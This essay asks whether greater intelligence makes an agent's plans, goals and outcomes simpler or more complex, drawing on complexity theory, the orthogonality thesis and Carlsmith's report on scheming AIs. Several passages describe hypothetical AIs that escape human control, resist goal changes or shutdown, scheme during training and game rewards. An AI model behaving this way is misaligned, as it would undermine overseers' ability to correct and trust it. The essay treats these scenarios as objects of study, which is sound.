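# Does greater intelligence lead to simpler or more complex action?

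## What can it mean for a plan to be simple or complex?

A superintelligent system is one that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every cognitive domain. Some people who study the prospect of such systems expect one to pursue its goals through short, direct plans, while others expect plans that no human could follow, even with every step written out.

Both views appear in replies to *The way AGI wins could look very stupid*, in which King (2023) argued that the winning strategy of an artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities) would look dumb to people. One reply held that an AI "would not over-complicate things when not necessary", since it would have no audience to impress. Another expected plans that do not break down into pieces small enough for human working memory. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer goes further in *What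 Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* He imagines humans who get satisfaction from killing anteaters in defence of ants, and who therefore start to farm anteaters. The ants could not have foreseen the farms, and nobody could explain the farms to them afterwards. Conitzer suspects that humans would be in the same position with a superintelligent AI.

These views conflict less than they seem to, because a plan can be both direct and impossible to follow. "Direct" describes the plan's length, or perhaps its lack of unnecessary steps, while "impossible to follow" describes whether a human can understand it.

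### Agents, goals and plans

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean something like skill at predicting, planning and choosing means to ends, whatever the ends are. Michael Timothy Bennett (2024), in *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, instead defines it by how little data a system needs before it can generalise, which makes it a measure of learning. Bostrom's definition fits a question about plans better. It also leaves open what the planner wants, in line with his orthogonality thesis that an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal.

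An agent is anything that chooses actions to achieve a goal, such as a person, a company or a chess program. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something the agent wants because it helps achieve another goal. For example, a cyclist who loves riding may have locked the bicycle in a shed and forgotten the padlock code. Riding is then the final goal, and opening the padlock is an instrumental goal.

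A plan is a course of action chosen to reach a goal in a given situation. A policy is a rule that determines what an agent does in each situation it may face. "Dial 402817" is a plan for one padlock, while "Read the code off the label and dial it" is a policy for every padlock that has a label. The outcome is the state of the world after the agent acts. Two plans that reach the same goal can have different outcomes, as when one leaves the padlock open and the other leaves it ruined.

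### One padlock, five measures

Suppose the padlock has six dials with ten digits each, which makes a million possible codes. The cyclist could try every code in order from 000000, dial the right code if they can find it out, or cut the lock off with bolt cutters. Which plan is simplest depends on how we measure simplicity.

| Measure | Try every code | Dial the right code | Cut the shackle |
|---|---|---|---|
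| Shortest description | A short loop, whatever the number of digits | About 20 bits for the code itself | One short instruction |
| Number of steps | Up to 1,000,000 codes | 6 digits | 1 cut |
| Computation needed to find the plan | Almost none | None for someone who knows the code, otherwise a search | Almost none |
| Dependence on the particular padlock | Same first code everywhere | Different first code for each padlock | Same cut everywhere |
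| Ease of understanding | Obvious | Obvious once the padlock opens | Obvious to anyone who knows bolt cutters |

**Description complexity**, also called Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces a thing. A short program can try every code by counting from 0 to 999,999, dialing each number and pulling. If the manufacturer drew the right code at random, it can't be summarized by a rule like this. Specifying one of a million equally likely codes takes log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 19.9 bits, or about twenty yes-or-no answers.

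For a six-digit code, the two plans are close in length, and in most programming languages the loop takes more typing than "dial 402817". For a thousand-digit code, the loop is hardly longer, but the code itself takes about 3,300 bits to specify. So a complete list of possibilities can be far simpler to describe than one particular entry on it.

The length of a plan's description depends on the language used. The physicist Charles H. Bennett (2012), in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, notes that description complexity is the same on every universal computer up to an additive constant, because each such computer can simulate the others. The constant is negligible for a very long object, but for a padlock code it can exceed the 20 bits at issue. Michael Timothy Bennett goes further, arguing that simplicity is a property of how a behaviour is expressed, not of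 the behaviour itself, and proving that in a vocabulary with a separate word for every possible fact, every behaviour can be expressed in a single word. Real agents and observers have finite vocabularies, so the proof does not make the measure useless, but anyone who calls a short plan "simple" needs to specify the language.

**The number of steps** has a similar weakness, although it looks like the most solid of the measures, because it depends on what counts as a step. Cutting the shackle is one step for a person and thousands of motor commands for a robot. The count also leaves out the work of designing, forging and selling the bolt cutters. Many one-step plans are short because earlier work went into a tool. If the size of a step is held fixed, though, the count reflects how much work it takes to carry out a plan, which description complexity misses. The loop that tries every code is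 short to describe, but at two seconds a code it could keep the cyclist at the shed door for 23 days.

**The computation needed to find a plan** is a separate measure of its complexity. The plan of trying every code takes no thought to find, but a lot of labour to carry out. Dialling the right code also takes no thought for someone who has found it written on a note. Anyone else has to search for the code or get information from outside, because intelligence doesn't help with guessing a random number.

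Charles H. Bennett proposed a related quantity called logical depth, which is roughly the time a computer needs to produce an object from a near-shortest description of it. He wanted to address a defect in description complexity, which gives its highest scores to strings of coin tosses even though they are trivial. The shortest program for such a string simply prints it, so the string is complex but shallow. Formally, an object is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that produces it in less than time d is at least s bits longer than it needs to be. This means that any program that produces a deep object quickly must already contain part of the result.

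A single padlock code is too short to be meaningfully deep, because a program of about 20 bits can print it. A better example of a deep object is a complete table of the shortest solutions to every position of a Rubik's cube. One sentence specifies the table, but as far as anyone knows, filling it in requires an enormous computation. Bennett also proved that a fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one. A deep plan is therefore evidence of a long computation in its past, whether the agent did the work or inherited the result.

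Depth measures how long it takes to compute an object from its description. Going the other way can also be hard, and Bennett calls an object *cryptic* when it is computationally difficult to recover a near-shortest description from the object. Suppose the owner resets the padlock every morning using a good secret cipher. Anyone with the key can quickly work out tomorrow's code, but an onlooker would find no pattern in a year of past codes, even though the rule behind them is short. People watching a very capable agent might be in the onlooker's position, so actions that look patternless would be weak evidence that no simple rule produced them.

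**Dependence on circumstances** concerns policies more than single plans. It is called policy complexity and is measured in bits, as the mutual information between situations and actions. A person who counts up from 000000 dials the same first code at every padlock in the shop. A person who always dials the right code first has to dial a different one at each padlock, so that first code carries about 20 bits of information about the padlock. A person using the bolt cutters makes the same cut everywhere unless a shackle is too thick. Policy complexity has little to do with length. A machine that ran through all million codes in order at every padlock, without stopping when the shackle opened, would perform a very long sequence of actions with a policy complexity of zero.

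**Ease of understanding** is the only one of the five whose definition requires a human, and it is probably what most people mean when they call a plan complex. A shorter plan can be harder to understand. A commenter on *The way AGI wins could look very stupid* quotes the cognitive scientist Thomas Griffiths on the Rubik's cube. The fastest human solvers need around 50 moves, using dozens to hundreds of memorised sequences to reach subgoals such as finishing one whole side. The shortest solutions never take more than 20 moves, but they have little structure for a person to follow. Griffiths says that people set subgoals because their computation is limited, and that an agent with enough computation could plan all the way to the end without any.

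A plan can also be hard to understand because the observer lacks knowledge. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) uses the term for cases where people cannot hold all of an agent's possible strategies in their minds. A companion page, *Strong uncontainability*, gives the example of someone from the 10th century who wonders how people in the 20th century cool their houses. They might suggest diverting a stream through the living room. If shown the exact blueprint of an air conditioner, they would not expect it to work without first learning how pressure relates to temperature and how electricity can drive a compressor. The obstacle is a few missing facts, which a patient teacher could supply, rather than the blueprint's length.

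How often a superintelligent system would leave people in that position depends on the field. Human psychology is rich and poorly understood, so there is room for surprises. Chemistry is understood well enough that *Strong uncontainability* predicts no agent, however intelligent, could turn lead into gold with non-radioactive chemical reagents, and noughts and crosses has no hidden options. The page also argues that people in the 10th century could not have anticipated the 20th, although both centuries' people were the same species, so it would be odd if the present generation were the first to know all the laws that matter. This is a fair reason to expect some unrecognisable plans, but a weaker reason to expect, as Conitzer does, plans that cannot be explained even afterwards, since the 10th-century householder could have learned the physics. The page leaves open whether such inexplicable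 plans are possible.

### A small circuit without a full explanation

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a circuit that is small by almost any measure but that its maker could not completely explain. Thompson used a genetic algorithm, a program that repeatedly copies, mixes and randomly alters the best-scoring designs in a population. Each design was a set of settings for a reconfigurable chip. The chip had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at five volts for one and zero for the other.

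The task would be easy with a clock on the chip, but Thompson didn't provide one. The search could use 100 logic cells, each of which responds within a few nanoseconds, while the tones have periods of 1 millisecond and 0.1 milliseconds. Many people thought the task was impossible with these constraints.

Each design was a string of 1,800 bits, about as much information as 225 characters of plain text. Thompson started with 50 random strings. He tested every design on the physical chip for five seconds and scored it by how much its average output voltage differed between the two tones. After two to three weeks and roughly a quarter of a million tests, the output switched cleanly.

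Thompson then froze cells at constant values to see which mattered, and only 32 of the 100 did. A few of those had no wired path to the output, yet freezing one of them severely degraded the circuit. Thompson suspected an influence through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. The circuit worked across the ten-degree temperature range that had occurred during the search and started to fail outside it. On a different patch of the same chip, the best design lost about 7% of its score. The 1,800 bits therefore specified all of the circuit's settings but only part of what made them work, because the circuit also depended on the physical properties of the silicon.

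In a later paper, *Analysis of Unconventional Evolved Electronics*, Thompson and Layzell found that the circuit goes completely still during the high half of each wave. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the end of that half, the output reflects how long it lasted. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced the effect. Thompson and Layzell's best guess was a slow charge or discharge somewhere in the chip. They didn't know how the circuit kept time, but they could still predict that it was very unlikely to go wrong after long use, because they had established that the whole circuit resets in every cycle.

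Thompson argues that the result was so strange because the genetic algorithm, unlike human engineers, did not need to break the system into parts and restrict how they interact. Engineers do this because they could not otherwise design the system on paper. The algorithm also had no model of the chip and no foresight, which limits what the case can show about intelligence. An agent that gets only one attempt cannot test a quarter of a million variants on the real thing, so it has to favour plans whose results it can work out in advance. The circuit does show, however, that having few parts does not make a solution intelligible.

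### Several questions in one

Once these measures are separated, the question of whether greater intelligence leads to simpler or more complex action becomes several questions. The first is whether an agent's final goals need a longer or shorter description as the agent becomes more intelligent. The second is whether its behaviour becomes simpler or more complex. This needs a separate answer because a one-sentence goal may require a million steps, and one line of code may generate all of them. The third is whether its mind becomes simpler or more complex. Simple behaviour does not settle this, since an agent may need a great deal of knowledge and computation to see that a single cut is enough. The last is whether the agent becomes more or less predictable, which depends on the observer as much as on the agent. If Anyone Builds It, in *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*,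 points out that a person playing against the chess program Stockfish cannot predict its moves but can easily predict who will win.

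## Does greater intelligence make an agent's goals simpler or more complex?

The final goal "make as many paperclips as possible" takes six words to state, while a full account of what one ordinary person wants from life would fill books, if anyone could write it. Before asking whether greater intelligence pushes an agent towards simple or complex goals, it helps to know whether intelligence restricts goals at all.

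### Which goals can an intelligent agent have?

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that an agent's intelligence places almost no restriction on what its final goal could be. On this view, a superintelligent system's only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, or to calculate the digits of pi for ever.

The main argument for the thesis follows from Bostrom's definition of intelligence as skill at finding means, whatever the ends. An intelligent agent searches possible plans for the one that best achieves its goal. The search works the same way whatever the goal is, much as route-planning software can look for the fastest route or the prettiest one with only a change in how it scores routes.

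A critic might object that a very intelligent agent would acquire beliefs, such as moral beliefs, that motivate it by themselves. Bostrom's thesis could still hold, because the agent could have another desire strong enough to override those beliefs, or it could be highly intelligent without ever acquiring them. The philosopher David Hume thought that no belief can motivate an agent without an accompanying desire. His view would support the thesis, but Bostrom doesn't rely on it.

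Bostrom cautions that a very unintelligent system might be unable to have very complex motives, because they take memory to store and processing power to apply. Greater intelligence therefore raises the limit on how complex an agent's goals can be, but a highly intelligent agent could still have only a simple goal, such as calculating pi.

Limited memory and processing power push in the opposite direction, towards simpler goals. An agent normally has reason to protect its final goals, since a future self with different goals would do less for the present ones. But Bostrom argues that an agent has a reason to delete part of a goal if that part takes a lot of memory or processing and is very unlikely ever to affect a decision. For example, an agent could save memory by deleting detailed preferences about the etiquette of a court that no longer exists. This pressure is probably weak, because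 it removes only the parts that hardly ever matter, and an agent with more memory has less need to save space.

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, the philosopher Stuart Armstrong defends a narrower version of the orthogonality thesis. An online draft of the paper concedes that the original, "taken literally, is false". For instance, an agent that wants to be stupid won't stay intelligent for long. An agent also couldn't function if its goal took five planets' worth of material to describe, or if checking the goal took five years each time. Armstrong therefore claims only that highly intelligent agents can have more or less any final goal "of feasible complexity" that doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. This sets an upper limit on a goal's complexity but no lower limit.

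Armstrong defends the narrower thesis by starting from AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that can be given any goal. No real computer could run AIXI, but suppose a similar agent with limitless resources had to design a machine that could exist in our world and would serve the same goal. If it could succeed, an intelligent real-world agent with that goal is possible. Anyone who rejects the thesis has to name a goal for which this agent would fail, and for which a human society with huge resources and a million years to work on the problem would also fail. This only shifts the burden of proof, but it's hard to see why making paperclips would be such a goal.

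Arbital, an online encyclopedia, takes the idea further. Its article *Orthogonality Thesis* explains that, in the strong form of the thesis, an agent can want something for its own sake without being any more twisted or less capable. If aliens offered us a million dollars for every paperclip, we would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them, and we would remember to eat and do useful research along the way. The article argues that an agent that simply wanted paperclips could reason just as well. The only obstacle would be the difficulty of the goal itself, and some goals are impossible for any agent, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. If the strong form is right, having a very simple goal does not make an agent less capable.

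All of these versions concern which agents are possible, and an agent can be possible without being likely. Intelligence and goals could be correlated even if every combination is possible, just as Dutch speakers are taller than average although a person of any height can learn Dutch. Bostrom says the thesis doesn't make it easy in practice to give a superintelligent system an arbitrary goal, and he expects simple goals to be easier to build in than human-like ones. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticises people who argue that an agent is possible and then talk as if they had shown it is likely, which makes hostile AI seem more probable than the argument warrants. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) adopts a modest reading of the thesis, on which training a very capable system doesn't guarantee that it has any particular final goal.

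So the thesis allows a superintelligent system to have a six-word goal or a very detailed one. It also allows for a process that tends to change an agent's goals as the agent becomes more intelligent.

### Would an intelligent agent give up a trivial goal?

Many people feel that a mind far more intelligent than ours would realize that making paperclips isn't worthwhile. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, develop this into a careful objection to an argument that AI threatens human survival. That argument combines the orthogonality thesis with the claim that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control.

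Müller and Cannon think that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. To escape human control, an AI would need general intelligence, like that of humans but greater. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways to reach a given goal. Humans can reflect on their goals and revise them. For example, a person raised to count grains of sand could think it over and stop. An AI with more general intelligence should be able to revise its goals too.

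Müller and Cannon illustrate the point with an imaginary, vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. In the usual stories, such a system can work out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent. Yet it never reaches the thought "Some things are more important than me winning at Go." To think of bribery, the program has to look beyond the board and consider what else is relevant to its situation. Müller and Cannon see no reason why it should do that but never consider whether winning is worthwhile.

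In 2023, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog gave a bolder version of the objection in *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*. It depends on moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. The blogger argues that an AI able to take over the world would have to know a lot of mathematics, that if it can discover mathematical facts it can also discover moral ones, and that if it were fully rational it would act on them.

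Bentham's Bulldog borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any that fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain next Wednesday. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that a fully rational person would lose this indifference, just as a fully rational AI would lose interest in paperclips. Bostrom discusses the same man and takes no stand on whether he is irrational. The man could still be superb at planning, which is all that intelligence means in the orthogonality thesis.

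Even if the objection succeeded, it would not show that greater intelligence makes goals more complex, because the objection is to worthless goals, and some worthwhile goals may be simple. Bentham's Bulldog, for example, expects a superintelligent system to conclude that pleasure is worth pursuing, and "make as much pleasure as possible" is no longer than the sentence about paperclips.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer the objection in *Why are you imagining a smart AI doing such stupid, trivial things?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine a "cube maximizer", an AI whose only objective is to make as many tiny titanium cubes as it can. It can understand itself completely and rewrite any part of itself. It also has accurate beliefs about happiness, including why humans find it appealing. But happiness isn't a cube, and an AI that rewrote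 itself to seek happiness would make fewer cubes. The cube maximizer makes no mistake in keeping its goal, because it is only trying to work out which action leads to the most cubes, not what it ought to do.

A footnote gives another version for readers who can't believe in an AI with a single objective. In this version, the AI has complicated preferences for all sorts of experiences and devices, but a few stars' worth of energy satisfies most of them, and it prefers to spend everything else on cubes. The argument still works. This version also shows that asking whether an agent's goals are simple or complex may be too blunt, because a full description of what this AI wants would be very long, but its simple preference for cubes would determine almost everything it did.

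The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, explains why reflection would rarely change such an agent's goal. Suppose something prompts a paperclip maximizer to consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It needs a standard to compare the two, and while it is deliberating, its goal is still to maximize paperclips. It therefore chooses whichever goal would lead to more paperclips, which is nearly always the one it already has.

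Häggström allows for exceptions. A more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip maximizer adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and offer to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The maximizer would then change its goal, because doing so leads to more paperclips.

Häggström also has an explanation for why the Go program never concludes that killing all humans has "negative utility". The program can consider the claim, but it measures utility in games won, so it rejects the claim as false if the killing would leave the number of wins unchanged. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to accept false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. Häggström admits that this explanation assumes a meaning of "utility" that depends on the agent's own goal, and that moral realism leaves some of the matter unsettled.

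The philosopher Leonard Dung considers the realist's case in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* It assumes that there are moral truths, that a superintelligent system would know them, and that a strong form of moral internalism is true, on which anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. The system would then seem bound to have some motivation to act morally. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% favoured internalism.

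Dung replies that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. Internalists accept that a professor of ethics could write excellent papers on right and wrong and feel no urge to act on them, but they deny that the professor would be making sincere moral judgements. If an AI said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, internalists would have to say that its judgement wasn't sincere either, but the harm would be the same.

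These replies seem right about an agent that has a definite final goal and reasons only about how to achieve it, but real minds may not work that way. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that the orthogonality thesis assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values, whereas an organism's intelligence evolved to serve its needs, and those needs shape what it learns. Dung discusses a related suggestion by the philosopher Peter Railton that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other. If so, a very intelligent system would tend to have some moral motivation too.

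Both suggestions concern how minds develop, so they could make some combinations rare without making them impossible. Dung also points to evidence against them from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system receives a numerical reward for what it does. Developers can choose almost any reward and train a system to become excellent at earning it. Some systems that play video games have learned to collect points by going in circles endlessly. Dung leaves open whether developers could train a superintelligent system on such varied rewards.

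### Does intelligence compress goals?

In 2024, the AI researcher Richard Ngo set out an argument that greater intelligence makes an agent's goals simpler. He did not endorse it, but presented it as an attempt to make sense of some of Yudkowsky's ideas. The argument concerns "squiggle maximizers", AIs that would fill the universe with some tiny pattern that means nothing to humans, such as a molecule of a certain shape.

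Ngo's argument begins with the claim that intelligence compresses representations. A representation is whatever stands for a thing in an agent's mind. Ngo thinks of intelligence as the ability to find patterns in the world and use them. Someone who recognises a cat in a grid of pixels can remember "cat" and a few details instead of every pixel, and a scientific law can summarise thousands of observations. Ngo therefore expects strong forces to push a superintelligent system's representations to become highly compressed.

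**An agent's goals are representations too**, and Ngo sees no sharp distinction between goals and beliefs. For humans, having a goal is often much like being deeply convinced that achieving it would be good. So any pressure that shortens an agent's beliefs should also shorten its goals.

Finally, Ngo claims that **the simplest goals resemble squiggle maximization**. A goal is simpler if the agent can judge each small part of the world separately and add up the results. It can count squiggles this way, but it can't measure freedom or justice one cubic nanometre at a time. A goal is also simpler if its limits don't depend on messy human concepts. Wanting squiggles everywhere within reach is simpler than wanting them only "in this room", because the AI doesn't need to know exactly where a room ends. If goals keep getting simpler as intelligence increases, they should end up resembling squiggle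 maximization.

Ngo finds a human parallel in utilitarianism, the family of moral theories on which people should maximize welfare. Some utilitarians think that welfare consists of a list of good things. Others count only the satisfaction of preferences, and hedonic utilitarians count only pleasure. The simpler theories leave out more of what people ordinarily care about. Extreme hedonic utilitarians talk of filling the universe with "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Ngo considers this close to squiggle maximization. This parallel is weak evidence. Readers pointed out that hedonic utilitarianism is a minority view among philosophers, and even Ngo agrees that most of its adherents are not fully committed to it.

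Ngo soon revised the claim about compression, because highly compressed knowledge is slow to use. In theory, all of chemistry follows from the Standard Model of particle physics, but deriving chemical facts from it is extremely hard. Even a superintelligent system would save time by storing the chemistry as well as the physics. Learning a compact theory can therefore increase the total amount a mind has to store.

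Ngo's example is a park ranger who knows a huge number of facts about the animals in the park and then learns the theory of evolution. The ranger could forget many of the facts and work them out again later, but it's more useful to keep them and use the theory to organise them and help predict things about any new species that moves in. Ngo uses the term **systematicity** for, roughly, the extent to which a mind arranges its representations in a hierarchy, so that it could derive those at the bottom from simple ones at the top. In the revised argument, greater intelligence makes representations more systematic.

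Ngo gives two reasons why this would affect goals as well as beliefs. An agent with many conflicting goals and no easy way to reconcile them will struggle to act coherently. An agent that pursues its goals hard will also keep running into cases that its concepts don't cover. Deciding each case arbitrarily would make its concepts more and more complicated, so it has reason to look for a few principles that cover all the cases.

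The revision makes the argument more believable but weakens the link to squiggles. An agent could bring its goals under a few principles and still care about many things, just as a country can organise its laws under a short constitution and still have thousands of pages of statutes.

One critic of Ngo's argument objects that a goal's description can get shorter without the goal changing. For example, a simple AI might be able to choose any whole number from 1 to 10 and want to choose 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. If it becomes more intelligent and learns the concept of an even number, it can represent its goal as "choose an even number", which is shorter but accepts the same five numbers. The description is shorter because the AI has a better vocabulary, and description complexity always depends on the vocabulary. The critic adds that the AI is finding shorter ways to represent whatever it already wants,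 and that nothing in this process leads it to search all possible goals for the simplest one.

This is a good objection as long as the numbers stop at ten. If the AI can later choose from 1 to 20, the list and the rule no longer match, because 12 is even but not on the list. An agent that has replaced its list with the rule will treat 12 as a success. Compression can therefore change what an agent pursues in situations its original goal did not cover, and a more intelligent agent is likely to bring about more of those situations.

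Ngo's own answer is that some goals stop making sense when the agent's beliefs improve. Suppose someone thinks the earth is flat and wants to reach its edge, and then learns that it's round. To keep exactly the same goal, they would have to imagine a flat earth in detail, with different laws of physics and a conspiracy to fake the photographs from space. It is much easier to adopt a related goal that makes sense on a round earth, such as going into space or reaching the poles.

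Ngo makes a similar point about air, which people once took for a basic substance. We now know it's about 78% nitrogen and 21% oxygen, with a little argon. Someone with a goal about air would have to decide whether a slightly different mixture still counts, and how to treat unusual pressures and temperatures. They might find it simpler to care about gases in general. In both cases, the new goal is simple in the agent's new understanding of the world, but differs from the old goal.

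These examples show that new knowledge can force an agent to change its goal, but not that the agent will choose the simplest replacement. The would-be explorer might ask what made the edge attractive and end up with a more detailed goal. The critic who gave the example of the even numbers similarly reports that each of their own real changes of outlook deepened their appreciation of how intricate the things worth caring about are.

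Another critic points out that more intelligent minds represent more things. The mathematician Terence Tao probably has a more compact understanding of calculus than most people do, but he also understands a lot of mathematics that they can't represent at all. He also has goals that they can't have, such as proving theorems whose statements they wouldn't understand. A dog seems to have more complex goals than a single-celled paramecium, and a human more complex goals than a dog. As intelligence increases, each goal might get shorter to describe while the whole collection of goals grows. Humans differ from paramecia in much more than intelligence, which weakens the comparison between species, but it's at least as good as the comparison with utilitarians.

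Ngo also raises a difficulty that seems more serious. An agent will usually resist large changes to its goals because they would make it less likely to achieve its current ones. It might even give up some intelligence to avoid such changes. Häggström's paperclip maximizer keeps its goal for this reason, and the resistance does not weaken as an agent becomes more capable. If compression simplifies goals at all, it probably does so in agents whose goals are still vague or in conflict, because they have no settled goal to protect.

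Yudkowsky, whose ideas Ngo was trying to reconstruct, is less sure that goals will be simple than the argument suggests. Yudkowsky guessed that about one in four uncontrolled superintelligences would spend most of their resources on tiny squiggles, but had never considered the question before and allowed that the guess could be off by a factor of ten or even a hundred. Yudkowsky also wouldn't be shocked if such systems had goals far more complicated than human ones. Training might give an AI new preferences much faster than evolution gave them to humans, and some might survive when the AI reflected on them. The AI might also pick up odd details when it first tried to put its goals in order, and then keep them permanently. Yudkowsky's worry about AI doesn't depend on its goals being simple, since a universe full of giant mechanical clocks would be as worthless as one full of squiggles.

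### Does training favour simple goals?

A separate argument for simple goals depends on how developers train AI systems and would apply even if intelligence itself had no effect on goals. Most current AI uses neural networks, which are programs with a vast number of adjustable values called parameters. Training changes these values little by little so that the network does better at its task. In *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers whether this process favours simple goals. His report is about whether an AI might be a "schemer", meaning one that behaves well during training in order to gain power later.

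Training may favour simple goals. The reason Carlsmith finds most compelling is that a network that needs fewer parameters to represent its goal can use the rest to perform better, and training rewards better performance. Training may also favour simple patterns in general, as when a network fits a straight line to a row of dots sooner than an elaborate curve. Many different goals could motivate an AI to scheme, so plenty of them would be very simple. The goal the developers intended, such as being helpful and honest, might be more complex.

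The main reply is that a complex goal takes very few extra parameters in a network that already has a model of the world. Carlsmith assumes that a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent concepts as complex as honesty. If it represents at least 10,000 such concepts, each takes up at most a million parameters on average, or a millionth of the model. Even this overstates how many parameters a simpler goal would save, because a schemer needs the concept of honesty to fake being honest, whether or not honesty is one of its goals.

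The only remaining difference is how many parameters it takes to make one concept rather than another the model's goal. Carlsmith supposes that the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, or about a thousand trillion, so a 50-bit label is enough to pick out any one of them. If each bit takes one parameter, a typical goal needs at most about 50 more parameters than the simplest one, which is one part in twenty billion of the whole model. The calculation is rough, since it assumes that the model labels its concepts efficiently, and Carlsmith stresses how uncertain it is what a network needs in order to turn a concept into a goal. But if the figure is anywhere near right, a simpler goal has very little advantage in training, and even less in larger models, where 50 parameters are a smaller share of the total.

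A strong preference for simplicity could also give a model a goal unrelated to its training. Suppose that "maximize hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal for a model with a detailed understanding of the world. If training selected strongly enough for simple goals, and the path it took made no difference, a model trained only to collect gold coins could end up with the goal of maximizing hydrogen, even though hydrogen had never come up in training. Carlsmith doubts this. The usual stories about schemers involve goals more closely connected to the training, such as continuing to get gold forever.

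## Does a simple goal produce simple behaviour?

A superintelligent system with a goal as short as the one about paperclips wouldn't necessarily follow a dull routine or leave behind a dull world. An agent with rich and varied goals might not create a rich and varied world either.

### Simple goals and simple outcomes

Arbital's *Complexity of value* gives the usual argument that human goals are complex. The philosopher William Frankena listed things that many cultures value for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure. Few of them seem to reduce to any of the others, so an AI that had to act well by human standards without further advice would need a lot of information about what humans want.

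In *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*, Wei Dai accepts that values can be complex but warns against assuming that the outcome must then be complex too. The post's example is an agent that most wants to fill the universe with "orgasmium", another name for hedonium. The agent may want many other things, but if this desire outweighs them all, a superintelligent system acting on the agent's behalf would leave the universe rather simple. Wei Dai adds that simple values don't necessarily lead to simple outcomes either.

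In the discussion under the post, one reader defended a link between simple goals and simple outcomes with a short proof. Suppose a town wants a flag made of 100 squares in a ten-by-ten grid, each black or white. A short program can list all 2¹⁰⁰ possible designs. Another short program can score a design, for instance by counting the pairs of neighbouring squares that differ in colour. A few more lines can join the two programs, keep the best design so far and print it at the end.

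The joined program produces the winning flag, which in this case is a chessboard pattern. The flag's description complexity, as the length of the shortest program that produces it, therefore cannot exceed the length of this one. In general, if K stands for description complexity,

K(best outcome) ≤ K(set of outcomes) + K(goal) + c,

where c is the length of the joining lines, which stay the same whatever the set and the goal. The inequality gives only an upper limit. A judge with a forty-page rulebook could still award the prize to a plain white flag, and a complex goal can lead to a simple outcome in the same way.

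The limit is weaker when several flags tie for the best score. Swapping the colours of the chessboard gives another flag with the same score, so specifying which of the two the town gets takes one extra bit. If the town asks only for exactly 50 black squares, about 10²⁹ flags qualify, and most of them take around 96 bits to pick out. The program might keep the first one it found, perhaps with the top half white and the bottom half black. An agent that chose among them by tossing coins would almost certainly get a flag with no pattern.

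Another reader raised this problem with an example from trigonometry. "Find a root of sin x" is a simple request, but any whole-number multiple of π is a root, even if the whole number is a random one with a million digits. The defender of the proof then gave up the claim that simple problems never have complex solutions, and claimed only that every solvable simple problem has at least one simple solution. This is a much weaker claim about what an agent will do. A goal that specifies only the number of paperclips leaves open where each one goes, so an agent could achieve it in a vast number of ways, most of them with long descriptions.

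The search in the proof could also take far too long. Checking a billion flags a second, the program would need about 40 trillion years, although a person can see almost at once that the chessboard wins. One reader proposed AIXItl as a simple agent that could pursue any goal. AIXItl is a version of the ideal agent AIXI that limits its computing time and the length of the programs it considers. Both limits could be a googolplex, a gigantic number with a short name. Tim Tyler, the main critic in the discussion, replied that an agent that had to finish in a reasonable time would need more built in, such as heuristic search or methods for proving theorems.

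An outcome with a short description can look complicated. Tyler's first example of complexity from a simple rule was a pattern of five cells in the Game of Life, a grid whose cells switch on and off according to a fixed rule. The pattern spreads into a mess that keeps changing for more than a thousand steps. Tyler later conceded that the mess has low description complexity, since a short program can reproduce it from the rule and the five cells.

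The four-colour theorem is a harder case. It says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring regions match. A reader pointed out that the theorem is easy to state but its only known proofs were very complicated. However, a short program could go through all possible proofs in order of length and print the first valid one. That proof might be very long and hard to follow, but the program would be a short description of it, so in Charles H. Bennett's terms the proof could be deep without being complex.

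### Filling the universe with one pattern

Tyler thought the real mistake was to assume that complex outcomes must come from complex values. "Have as many offspring as possible" is a concise goal, for example, but it has produced immensely diverse living things. Filling the universe with orgasmium would require travel between galaxies, molecular nanotechnology, nuclear fusion, the farming of stars and the conquest of any civilisation in the way. An agent with this simple desire would produce enormous complexity unless it died or someone stopped it.

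One reader replied that Tyler had confused complexity with difficulty, since a task can be extremely hard and still take few bits to specify. Another imagined a button that filled the universe with orgasmium by magic. Pressing it would produce the same outcome without any of the activity, and most people don't value that kind of complexity for its own sake. Tyler dismissed the button as fantasy.

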